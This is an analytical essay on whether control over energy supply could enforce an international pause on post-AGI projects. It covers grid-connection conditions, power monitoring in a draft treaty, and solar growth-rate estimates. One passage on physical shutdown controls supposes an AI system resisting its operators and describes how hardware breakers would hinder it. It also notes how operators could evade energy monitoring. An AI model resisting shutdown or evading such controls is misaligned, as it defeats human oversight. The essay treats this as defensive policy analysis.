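# Large energy installations as a point of control over post-AGI projects

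## What it would mean to control projects through their energy supply

Controlling the energy supply is one proposed way to restrain the very large projects that advanced artificial intelligence may make possible. Computing centres, factory complexes and launch sites all run on power, and the largest would need a great deal of it. If outsiders can detect that much power coming into use and someone can withhold it, governments might be able to enforce a promise not to build such projects, even without a world government.

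Suppose that AI systems can do most of the work that people do, a stage usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The United States, China and a handful of other powers agree not to start, for now, certain projects that nobody could undo, such as sending self-copying machines to other stars. They also agree to check on one another and respond to breaches, since there is no court or army above them. Some years later, one signatory, or a company on its territory, quietly decides to go ahead with a project that needs as much electricity as several large power stations produce. Could the others count on noticing, and could they stop it in time to make a difference?

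A post-AGI project is an undertaking that becomes possible only once AI can do most human work. Under a restraint regime, several powers promise not to start certain projects. They check on one another and respond when one of them breaks the promise.

### Why anyone would want to wait

The best-known case for such a pause comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He wants humanity first to bring the risk of destroying itself down to a low level and keep it there, then to take its time working out what it values, and only then to pursue the future it has chosen. The middle stage is the long reflection, during which humanity avoids irreversible steps. MacAskill had already used the term in interviews, which *Quotes about the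 long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects. He argues from past moral errors. Aristotle was clever and morally serious but still defended slavery, so people today are probably making mistakes just as large. MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, with as little as possible locked in beforehand, and compares the delay to the few minutes a person ought to spend thinking before choosing a career. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he again thought many centuries of reflection would be worthwhile before humanity settles other star systems. Proposed lengths vary widely. The *Long reflection* page of the EA Forum's wiki on effective altruism lists Ord's "centuries (or more)" beside a suggestion by MacAskill of perhaps a million years.

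Holding everyone to the pause looks like the hard part, because whoever breaks it first might gain enormously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how a nation or company that seized resources in space before others could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. A world government strong enough to forbid this is the obvious remedy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also count global government among the ways one set of values could become permanent. It would have no rival states to compete with, and AI could help preserve its constitution unchanged, so its first design might last for an extremely long time.

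Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, whose objections the EA Forum entry summarises, make a related criticism of the long reflection. They argue that nearly eliminating the risk of catastrophe would require large and irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection is meant to postpone. Founding a world government to protect the reflection would already settle one of its main questions. So it matters a good deal whether a weaker arrangement could protect it.

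Control over energy supply could be used to pause projects for very different lengths of time. Some people might want ten thousand years for philosophy, while a few powers might want only a decade to agree on who may use the asteroids, or on what legal standing to give AI systems that may have feelings. The mechanism would be the same, but it would have to last as long as the pause. Control that lasts fifteen years could be very valuable for the shorter purpose and close to useless for the longer one.

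### Restraint that rests on a scarce input

A chokepoint is an input that a project cannot do without and that few suppliers or places control. Inspectors who watch it can leave nearly everything else alone. Without one, a regime would have to look into every laboratory, workshop and server room where a forbidden project might begin, and surveillance on that scale is a large part of what people fear in a world government.

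Nuclear arms control works partly in this way. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track nuclear material rather than everything physicists do. States need to agree about the material and have some idea of what they will do if part of it goes missing, but they remain sovereign in other respects.

The same reasoning applies to a restraint regime. Several powers can each watch a chokepoint with their own satellites and analysts, so they do not all have to trust a single body. If the suppliers are in different countries, each can also refuse to serve a violator, and none needs authority over the others. The parties can set the limit in their agreement as a quantity, such as a maximum number of megawatts per site, which is easier to check than the purpose of every machine there.

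A chokepoint only works if somebody acts on it soon enough. The breakout time is the time between the first detectable breach and the point at which nobody can reverse it. If other parties can first detect a forbidden project when its builders lay the foundations, and it becomes irreversible two years later, they have two years to argue, threaten and cut off supplies. If they have only three weeks, they may be unable to stop the project even if they can monitor it perfectly.

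A chokepoint is something that projects cannot do without and that few suppliers or places control. Energy clearly meets the first condition for large projects. People disagree about whether it meets the second, and whether it still will in a world with much better technology.

### Power and energy

The two words have different meanings in physics, and the difference affects what a limit would achieve. Power is a rate, which engineers measure in watts. Energy is the total over time, in joules or watt-hours. A kettle that draws 2 kilowatts (kW) for half an hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh). Above the kilowatt come the megawatt (MW), the gigawatt (GW) and the terawatt (TW), each a thousand times the one before. Rough figures for four cases give a sense of scale:

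| | Average power | Energy over a year |
|---|---|---|
| A home in a rich country (electricity only) | about 1 kW | about 9 MWh |
| A facility that draws 10 MW | 10 MW | about 88 GWh |
| A large power plant at full output | 1 GW | about 8.8 TWh |
| World energy use | about 18 TW | about 158,000 TWh |

A 10 MW facility, such as a mid-sized data centre or an ordinary factory, draws as much power as ten thousand homes. A 1 GW plant could serve a hundred such facilities, and it would take about 18,000 plants of that size to match the world's energy use. That total of 18 TW covers all forms of energy. Electricity accounts for only about 3.5 TW, and most of the rest is fuel that people burn in engines, furnaces and boilers, or heat that power stations lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy production at roughly 0.01% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

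A computation that needs 1 TWh in total would take about six weeks at 1 GW, or a little over eleven years at 10 MW with suitably fewer machines. A ceiling on power therefore slows the computation without preventing it. That may be enough for a restraint regime, but it may not be if the regime has to last for centuries. Storage also allows a modest supply to feed a short burst of very high power. Ignoring losses, a battery that charges at 10 MW for a hundred hours can deliver 1 GW for one hour if its equipment allows.

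### Seeing an input and withholding it

People in this debate use "control" for two abilities that do not always go together. An input is observable if outsiders can detect that someone is using it and roughly how much. It is controllable if someone other than the user can withhold it or cut it off.

A very large solar farm on the high seas would be easy to see, but other governments could not cut off its energy supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention solar farms at sea and in space among the ways an early leader could establish a presence that others would find difficult to challenge, even where the law is unclear. Any government with decent satellite images could measure the area of the panels and estimate their output. But the farm would need no fuel deliveries or outside grid, so governments that wanted to stop it would need some other means, such as trade sanctions, a refusal to supply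 chips or spare parts, or force.

The term "controllable" is more useful if it covers only cases where someone can stop the flow of energy by refusing to provide it. A missile can also cut off the supply, but if that counted, everything within range of a missile would be controllable, and the term would not distinguish energy from any other target. An attack is better treated as a separate and much more dangerous response.

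It also matters who can cut the supply. A utility can disconnect a private company that breaks the rules, but it is unlikely to disconnect a project that its own government is running in secret. A regime among rival states therefore needs someone who is able and willing to cut the supply against that government's wishes, and for many inputs that means someone abroad.

### Computation, industrial expansion and ventures in space

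The projects that a regime might want to postpone fall roughly into three kinds, and they depend on energy in different ways.

Very large computation means data centres far larger than today's, running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, workers or soldiers. It depends directly on electricity, which the chips need for as long as they run. Some of the steps would be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that companies will create vast numbers of digital beings before anybody knows whether such beings can suffer. They add that if societies gave each AI instance one vote, this would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

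Industrial expansion means an economy in which machines build more machines without waiting for human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, describes three possible stages. People would first work under the direction of AI systems, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over manual work, including building robots and factories. Finally, very small machines would assemble things from the level of atoms upwards. The important quantity is how long the stock of physical capital takes to double. American manufacturing each year produces about half the value of its own physical capital, so the stock would double in roughly two years if all that output went into new capital. Allowing for better management by AI, Forethought estimates that the first doublings would take about a year or less. It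 suggests that later doublings could take days or weeks at the fastest, by analogy with how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply. These estimates are guesses that rest on other guesses, but they explain the concern about irreversibility: a country that led such an expansion could soon hold a decisive economic and military advantage. The machines would also build power plants, so an expansion that began on the public grid might not stay on it.

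Ventures in space range from mining asteroids to sending probes that copy themselves on arrival at other stars. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the solar system could eventually grow far larger than all industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it plausible that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Space ventures depend on power from Earth for their factories, fuel and launches, and perhaps for accelerating their first probes, until they have their own solar collectors in space.

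These kinds of project also support one another. A fast-growing industry would supply chips and electricity for computation and rockets for space, while the computation would design the next factories. A regime that restricted only one kind of project might fail to prevent it, because another kind could lead to it.

### Where opinions divide

One view is that energy supply is a usable means of control, because large projects need large installations that outsiders can find and somebody can switch off. A second view is that solar power and storage remove this means of control, because anyone with enough land and equipment could generate their own power and store it for the night. A third view is that controlling energy helps only alongside control of AI chips and the equipment for making them.

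The disagreement is over five factual questions. How much power would the projects need? Can outsiders detect a user that large? Who can cut the supply? Will future generation be concentrated in a few large plants, as it might be with fusion, or spread over many small ones? And could states that distrust one another maintain such a regime for as long as the pause requires?

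## The view that energy supply is a usable lever

The main statement of this view is *There May Be Powerful AI Safety Levers in the Energy Sector*, a May 2026 EA Forum post by Benevolent_Rain, a pseudonymous writer with a background in wind energy. The post is about dangerous AI systems in the coming years, so it deals almost entirely with data centres. It is more relevant to very large computation than to the other projects that a restraint regime might postpone.

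The argument starts with the difficulty of moving a data centre. People can copy a model, engineers can change employers, money crosses borders and smugglers can carry chips. But a site that draws several hundred megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers, a substation and usually a grid connection, and its builders need permission for most of these. Utilities already meter large customers, make them queue and sometimes disconnect them. Benevolent_Rain wants governments to add questions about AI to these existing powers. Grid engineers would withhold power or a connection until a competent safety or security agency had approved the site, so they would not have to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

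How much an authority could demand depends on how badly the operator needs the connection. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a briefing paper for a policy dialogue, reports that permits for new power plants and high-voltage lines can take more than a decade in the United States and the European Union. AI companies want gigawatts within a few years, so a place near the front of the queue is worth a lot to them. The same paper reports that China brought over 400 GW of new capacity online in a single year. Part of the scarcity therefore comes from Western permitting, and an authority in a country that builds quickly would have less to bargain with.

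### Before the power is connected

The mildest proposal is disclosure. When a developer asks for a very large connection, the authority could require the developer to state who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether it will train or run the most advanced models, and whether backup generators could keep it going through a disconnection. Governments would then know, before the largest systems were switched on, where they would run and who could use them. Governments currently know little of this. Tanner and colleagues found that technology companies face few if any requirements to disclose, in a consistent and verifiable form, even how much energy they use to train their models.

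Hydro-Québec, Quebec's main electricity utility, provides a precedent for asking what a computer is for. It has a separate rate class for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains", which covers businesses that devote at least 50 kW of installed capacity to mining or maintaining a cryptocurrency for payment. The utility can refuse an incomplete or incorrect application. If a customer requested power for another purpose and Hydro-Québec discovers blockchain computing there within five years of connection, the customer faces different cost obligations.

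The threshold is very low, since 50 kW would run only about fifty H100-equivalents. But an AI regulator would have a harder task than a utility checking whether a customer mines cryptocurrency. Mining is a fairly distinctive activity, whereas the regulator would want to know whether a site trains new models or only runs existing ones, and the same chips can do both.

Developers can also lie on a form, so Benevolent_Rain would add checks. The authority would send auditors, inspect records of who had used the machines, and test whether the shutdown equipment worked. An auditor might find that a site declared as ordinary cloud computing was training a frontier model, or that nobody there could comply with an emergency order. Many utilities already refuse to supply power to a new building until an electrical, building or fire inspector has approved it. North America also has mandatory cybersecurity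 standards for the equipment that keeps its main grid running.

Disclosure and checking matter little unless something depends on the result. Under the next proposal, conditional access, an authority could refuse a connection, grant a smaller one or move the applicant down the queue. It could also offer only non-firm service, which the utility may interrupt, or forbid later expansion. Stopping a project at this stage would cause the least disruption, because the operator has not yet trained anything and no hospital or bank relies on the site.

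Ireland and Singapore both set conditions on new data centres, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that Irish data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and that in 2022 the grid operator froze new projects except those that could generate their own power. The Irish regulator has since adopted a connection policy that requires new data centres to provide new generation, both renewable and dispatchable (able to run on demand). Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. Its government invites applications for a fixed amount of capacity, at least 200 MW in the current scheme, and more may be available for projects that use new kinds of green energy.

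Both cases show that a government can ration power to a wealthy industry and still attract applicants. Singapore's version would suit a restraint regime well, because the state sets the total and chooses among the applicants. Ireland's could work against one, because it relieves the grid by encouraging data centres to bring their own power stations, which makes them less vulnerable to disconnection. Energy regulators trying to prevent power shortages may therefore weaken a lever that arms controllers would want to keep.

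### While the site is running

A building can look the same for years while the models inside it become far more dangerous. Ongoing monitoring would require the operator to report new chips, new classes of model, changes of major customer and unusual growth in power use, and to have its declarations recertified periodically. This would let an authority learn that a site had changed its purpose, which a one-off permit cannot do.

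The EU already requires data centre operators with more than 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report each year on their energy and water use, their waste heat and whether they provide services to the grid. Tanner and colleagues suggest that officials could use the data to infer how new AI capacity affects electricity demand. The reports would also give an AI regulator a list of sites and their sizes, which is a useful starting point for inspections. But they do not cover what the computers are doing, so the regulator could not tell from them whether a breach had occurred.

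Emergency curtailment would go further by giving officials legal power to order a cut in supply to a particular site. Benevolent_Rain imagines a strange event, such as a wave of automated cyberattacks, in which investigators suspect one or two facilities but aren't sure. Cutting power to those facilities would be crude, but it might give investigators more time. The law would have to specify the triggers, the evidence required and the time limits in advance, and provide for a review afterwards.

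Grid operators have disconnected customers in many ordinary emergencies, and some large computing customers have agreed in advance to be interrupted. Google has signed contracts with American utilities to reduce data-centre demand by up to 1 GW at critical times. Hydro-Québec has stricter terms for blockchain customers, which let it limit them to 5% of their recent peak demand on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

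Three hundred hours is about 3.4% of a year, so a customer running at a constant rate would lose about that share of its annual computation if the utility used all of them. These terms work well for getting a grid through cold winter evenings, but for a restraint regime they show only that a utility can quickly reduce the load of a willing customer. Stopping a forbidden project would require a right to keep the power off for as long as the dispute lasted.

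Tanner and colleagues describe a trial of curtailment at an Oracle data centre. When the grid was under stress, software slowed or paused less urgent jobs, cutting the site's power draw by 25% for three hours without reducing service quality. Operators can therefore sort their work by urgency, and Benevolent_Rain hopes regulators could use such sorting to learn what runs where. But the software also redirected some users' queries to data centres in other regions. An operator ordered to curtail a dangerous system might do the same, and the authority would then need to cut power at every site that could take over the work.

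Someone must also be able to carry out a shutdown inside the building. Large data centres typically have emergency power-off switches, manual breakers and controls for their backup supplies, all meant to protect staff and equipment. An authority would map these, find out who can operate them, and check that the machines would not restart. Manual controls are attractive because a person can open a breaker even when the building's control software has failed or been tampered with. An AI system resisting its operators would have to deal with technicians, locked rooms and fuel supplies as well as code. Benevolent_Rain thinks this might force such a system to wait and plan for longer, which would give people more chances to notice.

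Physical controls can also depend on software. The TRITON malware, for example, was designed to manipulate industrial safety systems, which shut a plant down when it exceeds safe limits. A breaker that a technician pulls by hand depends less on software than one operated over a network.

The remaining proposal is to regulate private generation, since operators could escape much of the effect of the grid-connection rules by installing gas turbines behind the meter. Authorities might require a safety review before anyone builds a large private power supply for a data centre, extend emergency orders to on-site generators, and track fuel contracts. This is the most ambitious proposal on the list and the least developed. Benevolent_Rain mostly poses it as a set of questions, including how easily a determined operator could evade national energy controls altogether.

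### Electricity in a draft treaty

All of these measures operate within one country, but the members of a restraint regime would also need to check on each other. The most detailed attempt to include power data in such an arrangement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly below the level of near-frontier models in 2025. It would also require any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

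The draft uses electricity mainly as evidence. Governments would look for undeclared data centres by searching for unexplained power use, since a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Inspectors might then visit every aluminium smelter and desalination plant with comparable demand to check that nobody had converted it. At declared sites, measurements of power, heat and network traffic would help show what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues do not think such outside measurements would be enough alone, and they also list cameras, resident inspectors and controls built into the chips. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the machines off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

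They also expect electricity data to be easier to share than most intelligence because it is generally less sensitive. They offer little argument for this, but it is plausible. A state can hand over a site's power readings without exposing an informant or its training code, though readings from a military base would be more sensitive. Easier sharing would matter in a regime of rivals, where an accusation carries more weight if the accuser can show everyone the evidence.

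The draft also rates each method by the cluster sizes it would help with. The table gives the ratings for countries checking on one another, and the time each cluster would take to reach the banned level of training. The power column assumes about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach the banned level | Value of power monitoring, according to Scher and colleagues |
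|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | about 3 hours | very useful |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | very useful |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | none listed |
| 100 | 100 kW | 117 days | none listed |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | none listed |

The draft rates power monitoring as only "somewhat useful" to a government searching its own territory, even at the two largest sizes. This is probably because the government has better methods, such as compulsory reporting, sales records and searches.

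A cluster of 1,000 chips draws too little power for monitoring to help, yet it could complete a forbidden training run in under a fortnight. The treaty would have to catch it through chip sales, inspections and informants. Ordinary utility records might do better here than foreign analysts, because utilities bill even small loads. The EU's 500 kW reporting threshold corresponds to roughly 500 H100-equivalents, which would need a little over three weeks to reach the banned level. Hydro-Québec's 50 kW threshold corresponds to a cluster that would need nearly eight months. A utility's records will help other countries only if its own government wants the truth to be known.

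Much larger projects would be easier to control through their energy supply. If a project that a regime wants to postpone needs gigawatts for years, the gap between 10,000 chips and 16 hardly matters. The gap matters for the treaty because the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous model, and one training run could be enough to create it.

### Does a second layer add protection?

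Benevolent_Rain defends energy controls as one layer of defence in depth, a set of imperfect safeguards that a violator must get past one after another. Safety tests may miss a dangerous ability, companies may cut corners under competitive pressure, and smugglers may evade export controls. Energy controls will fail too, but perhaps for partly different reasons, in which case the combination would be safer than any single layer.

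A second layer of control is useful only to the extent that it stops violators who have evaded the first, so the value of adding energy controls to chip controls depends on how different the reasons for their failures are. Suppose, for illustration, that chip controls miss 10 in 100 violators and energy controls alone miss 30 in 100. If the failures are unrelated, 3 in 100 violators evade both. But those who evade chip controls may be mostly rich, patient organisations that can also build private power plants. Energy controls might then miss nine in ten of them, and 9 in 100 violators would evade both, almost as many as evade chip controls alone.

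The best argument for energy controls is that they could catch smuggled or stockpiled hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Those chips may be missing from the sales records that chip controls rely on, but they still need electricity, between 100 MW and 1 GW in total. If their owners gathered them in a few large halls, power monitoring would have a good chance of detecting them. A circuit breaker is similarly independent of software, as long as the software cannot operate it.

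Other failures would affect chip and power controls at the same time. An operator who splits a computation among many small sites stays below both limits, and one who moves abroad escapes both sets of domestic rules.

Better algorithms are probably the most serious problem for both chip controls and energy controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips and 10 MW today would take about 1,100 chips and 1.1 MW in two years. Neither chip inspectors nor electricity analysts would then be able to detect it. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms largely for this reason, and energy controls could not replace that restriction.

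Energy controls seem worth adding to guard against smuggling, careless companies and software failures. They add much less protection against a state that sets out to defeat the whole system, which is the violator that great powers in a restraint regime have most reason to fear.

### Where the lever is weak

Benevolent_Rain concedes much of this and says more than once that energy will not solve AI safety. On this account, the lever is weakest where dangerous capabilities become cheap, dispersed, foreign, hidden or hard to distinguish from ordinary computing. Some of the worst misuse, including help with biological weapons, may never need a large data centre.

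Emergency power cuts can also do unintended harm. The building that houses a dangerous system may also serve hospitals, banks or telephone networks, and a sudden loss of power could destroy evidence that investigators need. Officials who know this will hesitate, and an operator could prolong the delay by hosting essential services alongside the forbidden work. Benevolent_Rain proposes that operators classify their critical services in advance, so that an authority would at least know which ones a power cut would interrupt.

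Politics is another obstacle. Energy regulators may have no legal authority over how computers are used, and may not want it. Companies would lobby for high thresholds, vague categories and exemptions, and the resulting rules might accomplish very little. Governments might decide that an unlikely catastrophe does not justify slower grid connections or more expensive electricity.

The post gives too little weight to the danger of abuse. A chokepoint appeals partly because it spares the rest of society from inspection, but a meter reading doesn't reveal whether a training run is forbidden or legal, so the proposals extend to customer lists, access logs and descriptions of what each machine is doing. Benevolent_Rain acknowledges that governments could use such records for surveillance, censorship or favouritism, and asks for confidentiality, time limits and review. Limiting only the total power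 of each site would avoid most of this intrusion, but it would also restrict harmless computing.

Benevolent_Rain also grants that energy is less concentrated than chips, because people can generate electricity in many places. The levers work on an operator who still needs something from a utility, a fuel supplier or a planning office.

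## The view that solar power and storage remove the lever

An operator with enough solar panels and batteries needs no fuel supplier or grid connection, and nobody can withhold sunlight. Panels are mass-produced as identical units, so even a very large supply needs no large power station. If post-AGI projects ran on such equipment, most of the measures that Benevolent_Rain proposes could not be applied, because there would be no connection queue, utility breaker or gas contract.

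The usual doubt is whether solar power could expand fast enough. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an industry doubling every few months could not power itself with them. It would need fuels or reactors, which somebody might refuse to supply. The most detailed reply is *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts on how fast an economy could grow once machines do all the work. In the fourth part, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a solar power system designed for rapid expansion could take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, and could double every few weeks.

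That result is an upper bound on growth rather than a forecast. It concerns only speed, so whether fast-growing solar power would also escape outside control needs a separate argument.

### How payback time limits growth

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. In Binder's example, a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. If a large field of these panels put all its output into making more of them, each day it would produce a tenth of the energy needed to copy itself, so it would grow by about a tenth. The growth would compound because the new panels would help make the next ones.

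More generally, if a system has a payback time T, adding one watt of capacity costs as much energy as one watt delivers over the time T. A system with an output of P watts can therefore add at most P/T watts per unit of time, which gives

growth rate ≤ 1/T

At that rate the system doubles in T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T. With a ten-day payback, it doubles every seven days at best. Using energy for anything else slows the growth, as do shortages of labour, materials or machines.

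The ceiling set by energy payback time applies to an economy that makes its own power equipment. A single company can buy panels made with other people's energy, and can reach a gigawatt as fast as its suppliers deliver. So slow payback never forced any particular data centre to rely on the grid. Payback time matters most for self-expanding industry and for a builder that outside suppliers have cut off.

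### Solar power with today's technology

Binder starts with the 2017 American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He then assumes that robots and computers do the work, factories run around the clock as they might in wartime, and equipment that only serves human workers disappears. If everything runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms, power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years. Solar capacity could double in about 13 months at best, and the whole economy in about 17.

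Power is by far the slowest sector to replace its own capital in this version of the economy. Machine-tool makers do so in about a month and steelworks in less than three weeks. With fossil fuels, power generation also takes about a month, and the whole economy could double in roughly seven months. A builder in a hurry would therefore burn fuel, which helps anyone trying to control projects through fuel suppliers.

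In an appendix to the first part of the series, Binder estimates that building five times today's stock of capital would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, but only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate. Using the costs expected for 2030 and slightly more cautious assumptions about factories, Binder estimates that the economy could double in about 18 months on solar power with four hours of storage, and in about 17 months on nuclear power. With present methods, solar therefore allows no faster growth than nuclear, and the case for it depends on a different kind of panel.

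### A power system built to last a year

Most of the mass of a modern panel is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. In an industry that doubles every few weeks, nearly all the panels are new, so durability adds very little value. Binder therefore designs every component to last one year and use as little material as possible.

The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would roll it out on the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared that passes through. Thin coatings keep out water and resist scratches. Binder assumes that the film converts about 25% of sunlight into electricity; the laboratory record for cells of this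 type is 28%.

A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. After losses from dust, heat and wiring, the film delivers about 40. Making a square metre takes roughly 4.1 MJ, about half of it for the plastic, or 0.10 MJ per watt of average output. The film therefore takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used in its own manufacture.

Binder chooses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust in air. The main attraction is that the ore takes almost no energy to obtain, while any other storage material takes a lot of energy to make. Lithium-ion also needs about ten times as much material for the same storage. However, an iron-air battery returns only about 55% of the electricity put into it, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion, so the panel field has to be about a third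 larger to make up for the loss.

The remaining parts are copper cables, a converter for each hectare of panels and, for a distant user, an aluminium line on steel towers. The table gives the energy needed to build each part, in MJ per watt of average output, for a user beside the panels and a user 1,000 km away.

| Design | Panels | Cables, converters and lines | Batteries | Total | Payback time |
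|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 0.10 | 0.05 | none | 0.15 | 1.7 days |
| On site, with storage | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 0.11 | 0.95 | none | 1.06 | 12.3 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

The ten-day payback is for the last design, which includes a long power line. The line and its equipment account for nearly two thirds of the energy needed to build it. If an operator instead puts the factory or data centre beside the panels and stores power for the night, the payback falls to 4.3 days. This may be the calculation's most important result for the question of control, because it means that a project can expand faster off the grid, where it doesn't need long-distance transmission.

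Nearly all of the improvement over today's panels in Binder's figures comes from making things thin and letting them wear out early. The figures use the energy it takes today to make a kilogram of each material. For steel and aluminium, the best plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows. If every process reached its minimum, the payback time of the long-distance design would fall to 3.4 days.

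Nobody has built such a system. Binder worked out the design with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. But he thinks a payback of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy needed to build the system is spread over many components. That seems right, since doubling the energy needed to make the film would raise the payback of the long-distance design from 10.4 days to about 12, and doubling it for the lines and converters instead would raise the payback to about 17.

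### Would the film last, and are there enough materials?

Perovskite has a poor record outdoors. Power Roll, a British maker of perovskite films, said in an interview in PV Tech's *Maker of novel architecture for perovskite solar films envisions UK gigafactory* that several modules had passed accelerated ageing tests and then failed in real weather. The company wants to sell such films, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. It also said that newer formulations are doing better, though it has an interest in saying so. The batteries' durability is also unproven, because their catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests and a year of service is nearly nine thousand. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, which would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to 50%.

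Early failure of the film matters less when the system is growing quickly. If capacity doubles every 16 days, only about 7% of all the film ever made is more than two months old, so film that lasted two months instead of twelve would hardly slow the expansion.

Short-lived panels would be a drawback for a project that had stopped growing. If a system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it, replacing it once a year takes about 3% of its output, and replacing it every two months takes about 17%. Such a project would probably do better with ordinary long-lived panels, since it would no longer need to recover that energy quickly.

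Solar power and storage would require modest quantities of material. On Binder's figures, generating a steady gigawatt on site would take about 3,400 tonnes of film and 27,000 tonnes of batteries, of which three quarters is iron ore. A coal-fired station with the same output burns the same total weight of coal in three or four days. The solar operator would have to replace the equipment about once a year and could stockpile a replacement set in advance.

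Two rarer elements might run short. The table compares what the long-distance design needs with known reserves, meaning deposits that miners could profitably work today.

| Element | Needed for 18 TW (today's world energy use) | Needed for 100 TW | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 million tonnes | 0.31 million tonnes | at most 0.19 million tonnes |
| Iodine | 1.6 million tonnes | 9.1 million tonnes | 6.3 million tonnes |

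Iodine and caesium reserves would both run out somewhat short of 100 TW. Producers could extract more iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium is harder to find, but only the light-absorbing layer needs it, and Binder thinks recipes without it should be possible. A limit at several times the world's present energy use would come far too late to help a restraint regime meant to stop a project at a tiny fraction of that size. Caesium could be a useful chokepoint only if the operators of a few mines refused to sell it, and then only until someone developed a good film without it.

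### Factories and delays

Binder corrects for two simplifications in the payback figures so far. The figures include the energy that goes into the panels, lines and batteries, but not into the smelters and workshops that make them. They also treat all the energy as if the builder used it at the moment the system starts to run.

Delay works like compound interest. Suppose the system doubles every ten days, and the builder uses some energy to smelt copper ten days before the finished field produces anything. Spent on expansion instead, that energy would have become twice as much by then, so it should count double. If the average delay is D and the growth rate is g, the limit changes from gT = 1 to roughly

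g × T × e^(gD) = 1

For the long-distance design with storage, Binder estimates an average delay of 2.4 days, mostly for installation and waiting for the next sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but those metals account for little of the energy. Including the average delay raises the shortest possible doubling time from about 7 days to about 9.

Factories make a larger difference. In an ordinary economy a smelter works for decades, so the energy used to build it adds almost nothing to each tonne of metal. In a fast-growing economy the average age of a machine is only 1/g, where g is the growth rate, so the energy used to build it has been spread over much less output. Binder gives each machine a breakeven time, the time it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules (TJ) to build and produces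 metal that embodies about 62 TJ a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. A factory for silicon power switches takes 151 days.

The payback time then depends on how fast the system grows. If T₀ is the payback with free factories, and K is the sum over every step of its direct payback time multiplied by its breakeven time, then

T = T₀ + gK, and since gT = 1, Kg² + T₀g = 1

For the long-distance design with storage, T₀ is 10.4 days and K is 154 square days. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Once Binder adds the delays, including the time to build the factories themselves, the figure becomes 16. The same steps for all four designs give these shortest doubling times:

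| Design | Payback alone | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The weakest inputs are the build times. Binder had an AI model estimate them, and the estimates were two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest furnaces. The fastest large factory he cites, Tesla's in Shanghai, took 168 days. Robots that work day and night would presumably be quicker, but nobody knows by how much. The conclusion still holds under a much more pessimistic guess. A rough calculation with Binder's method, allowing 168 days for every plant, gives a doubling time of about a month for the long-distance design with storage. Binder gets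 a similar answer, 32 days before delays, when he assumes that factories need as much capital as they do today. He also tries adding up to twelve days of transport and waiting at each link of the supply chain, and all four designs still double within about a month.

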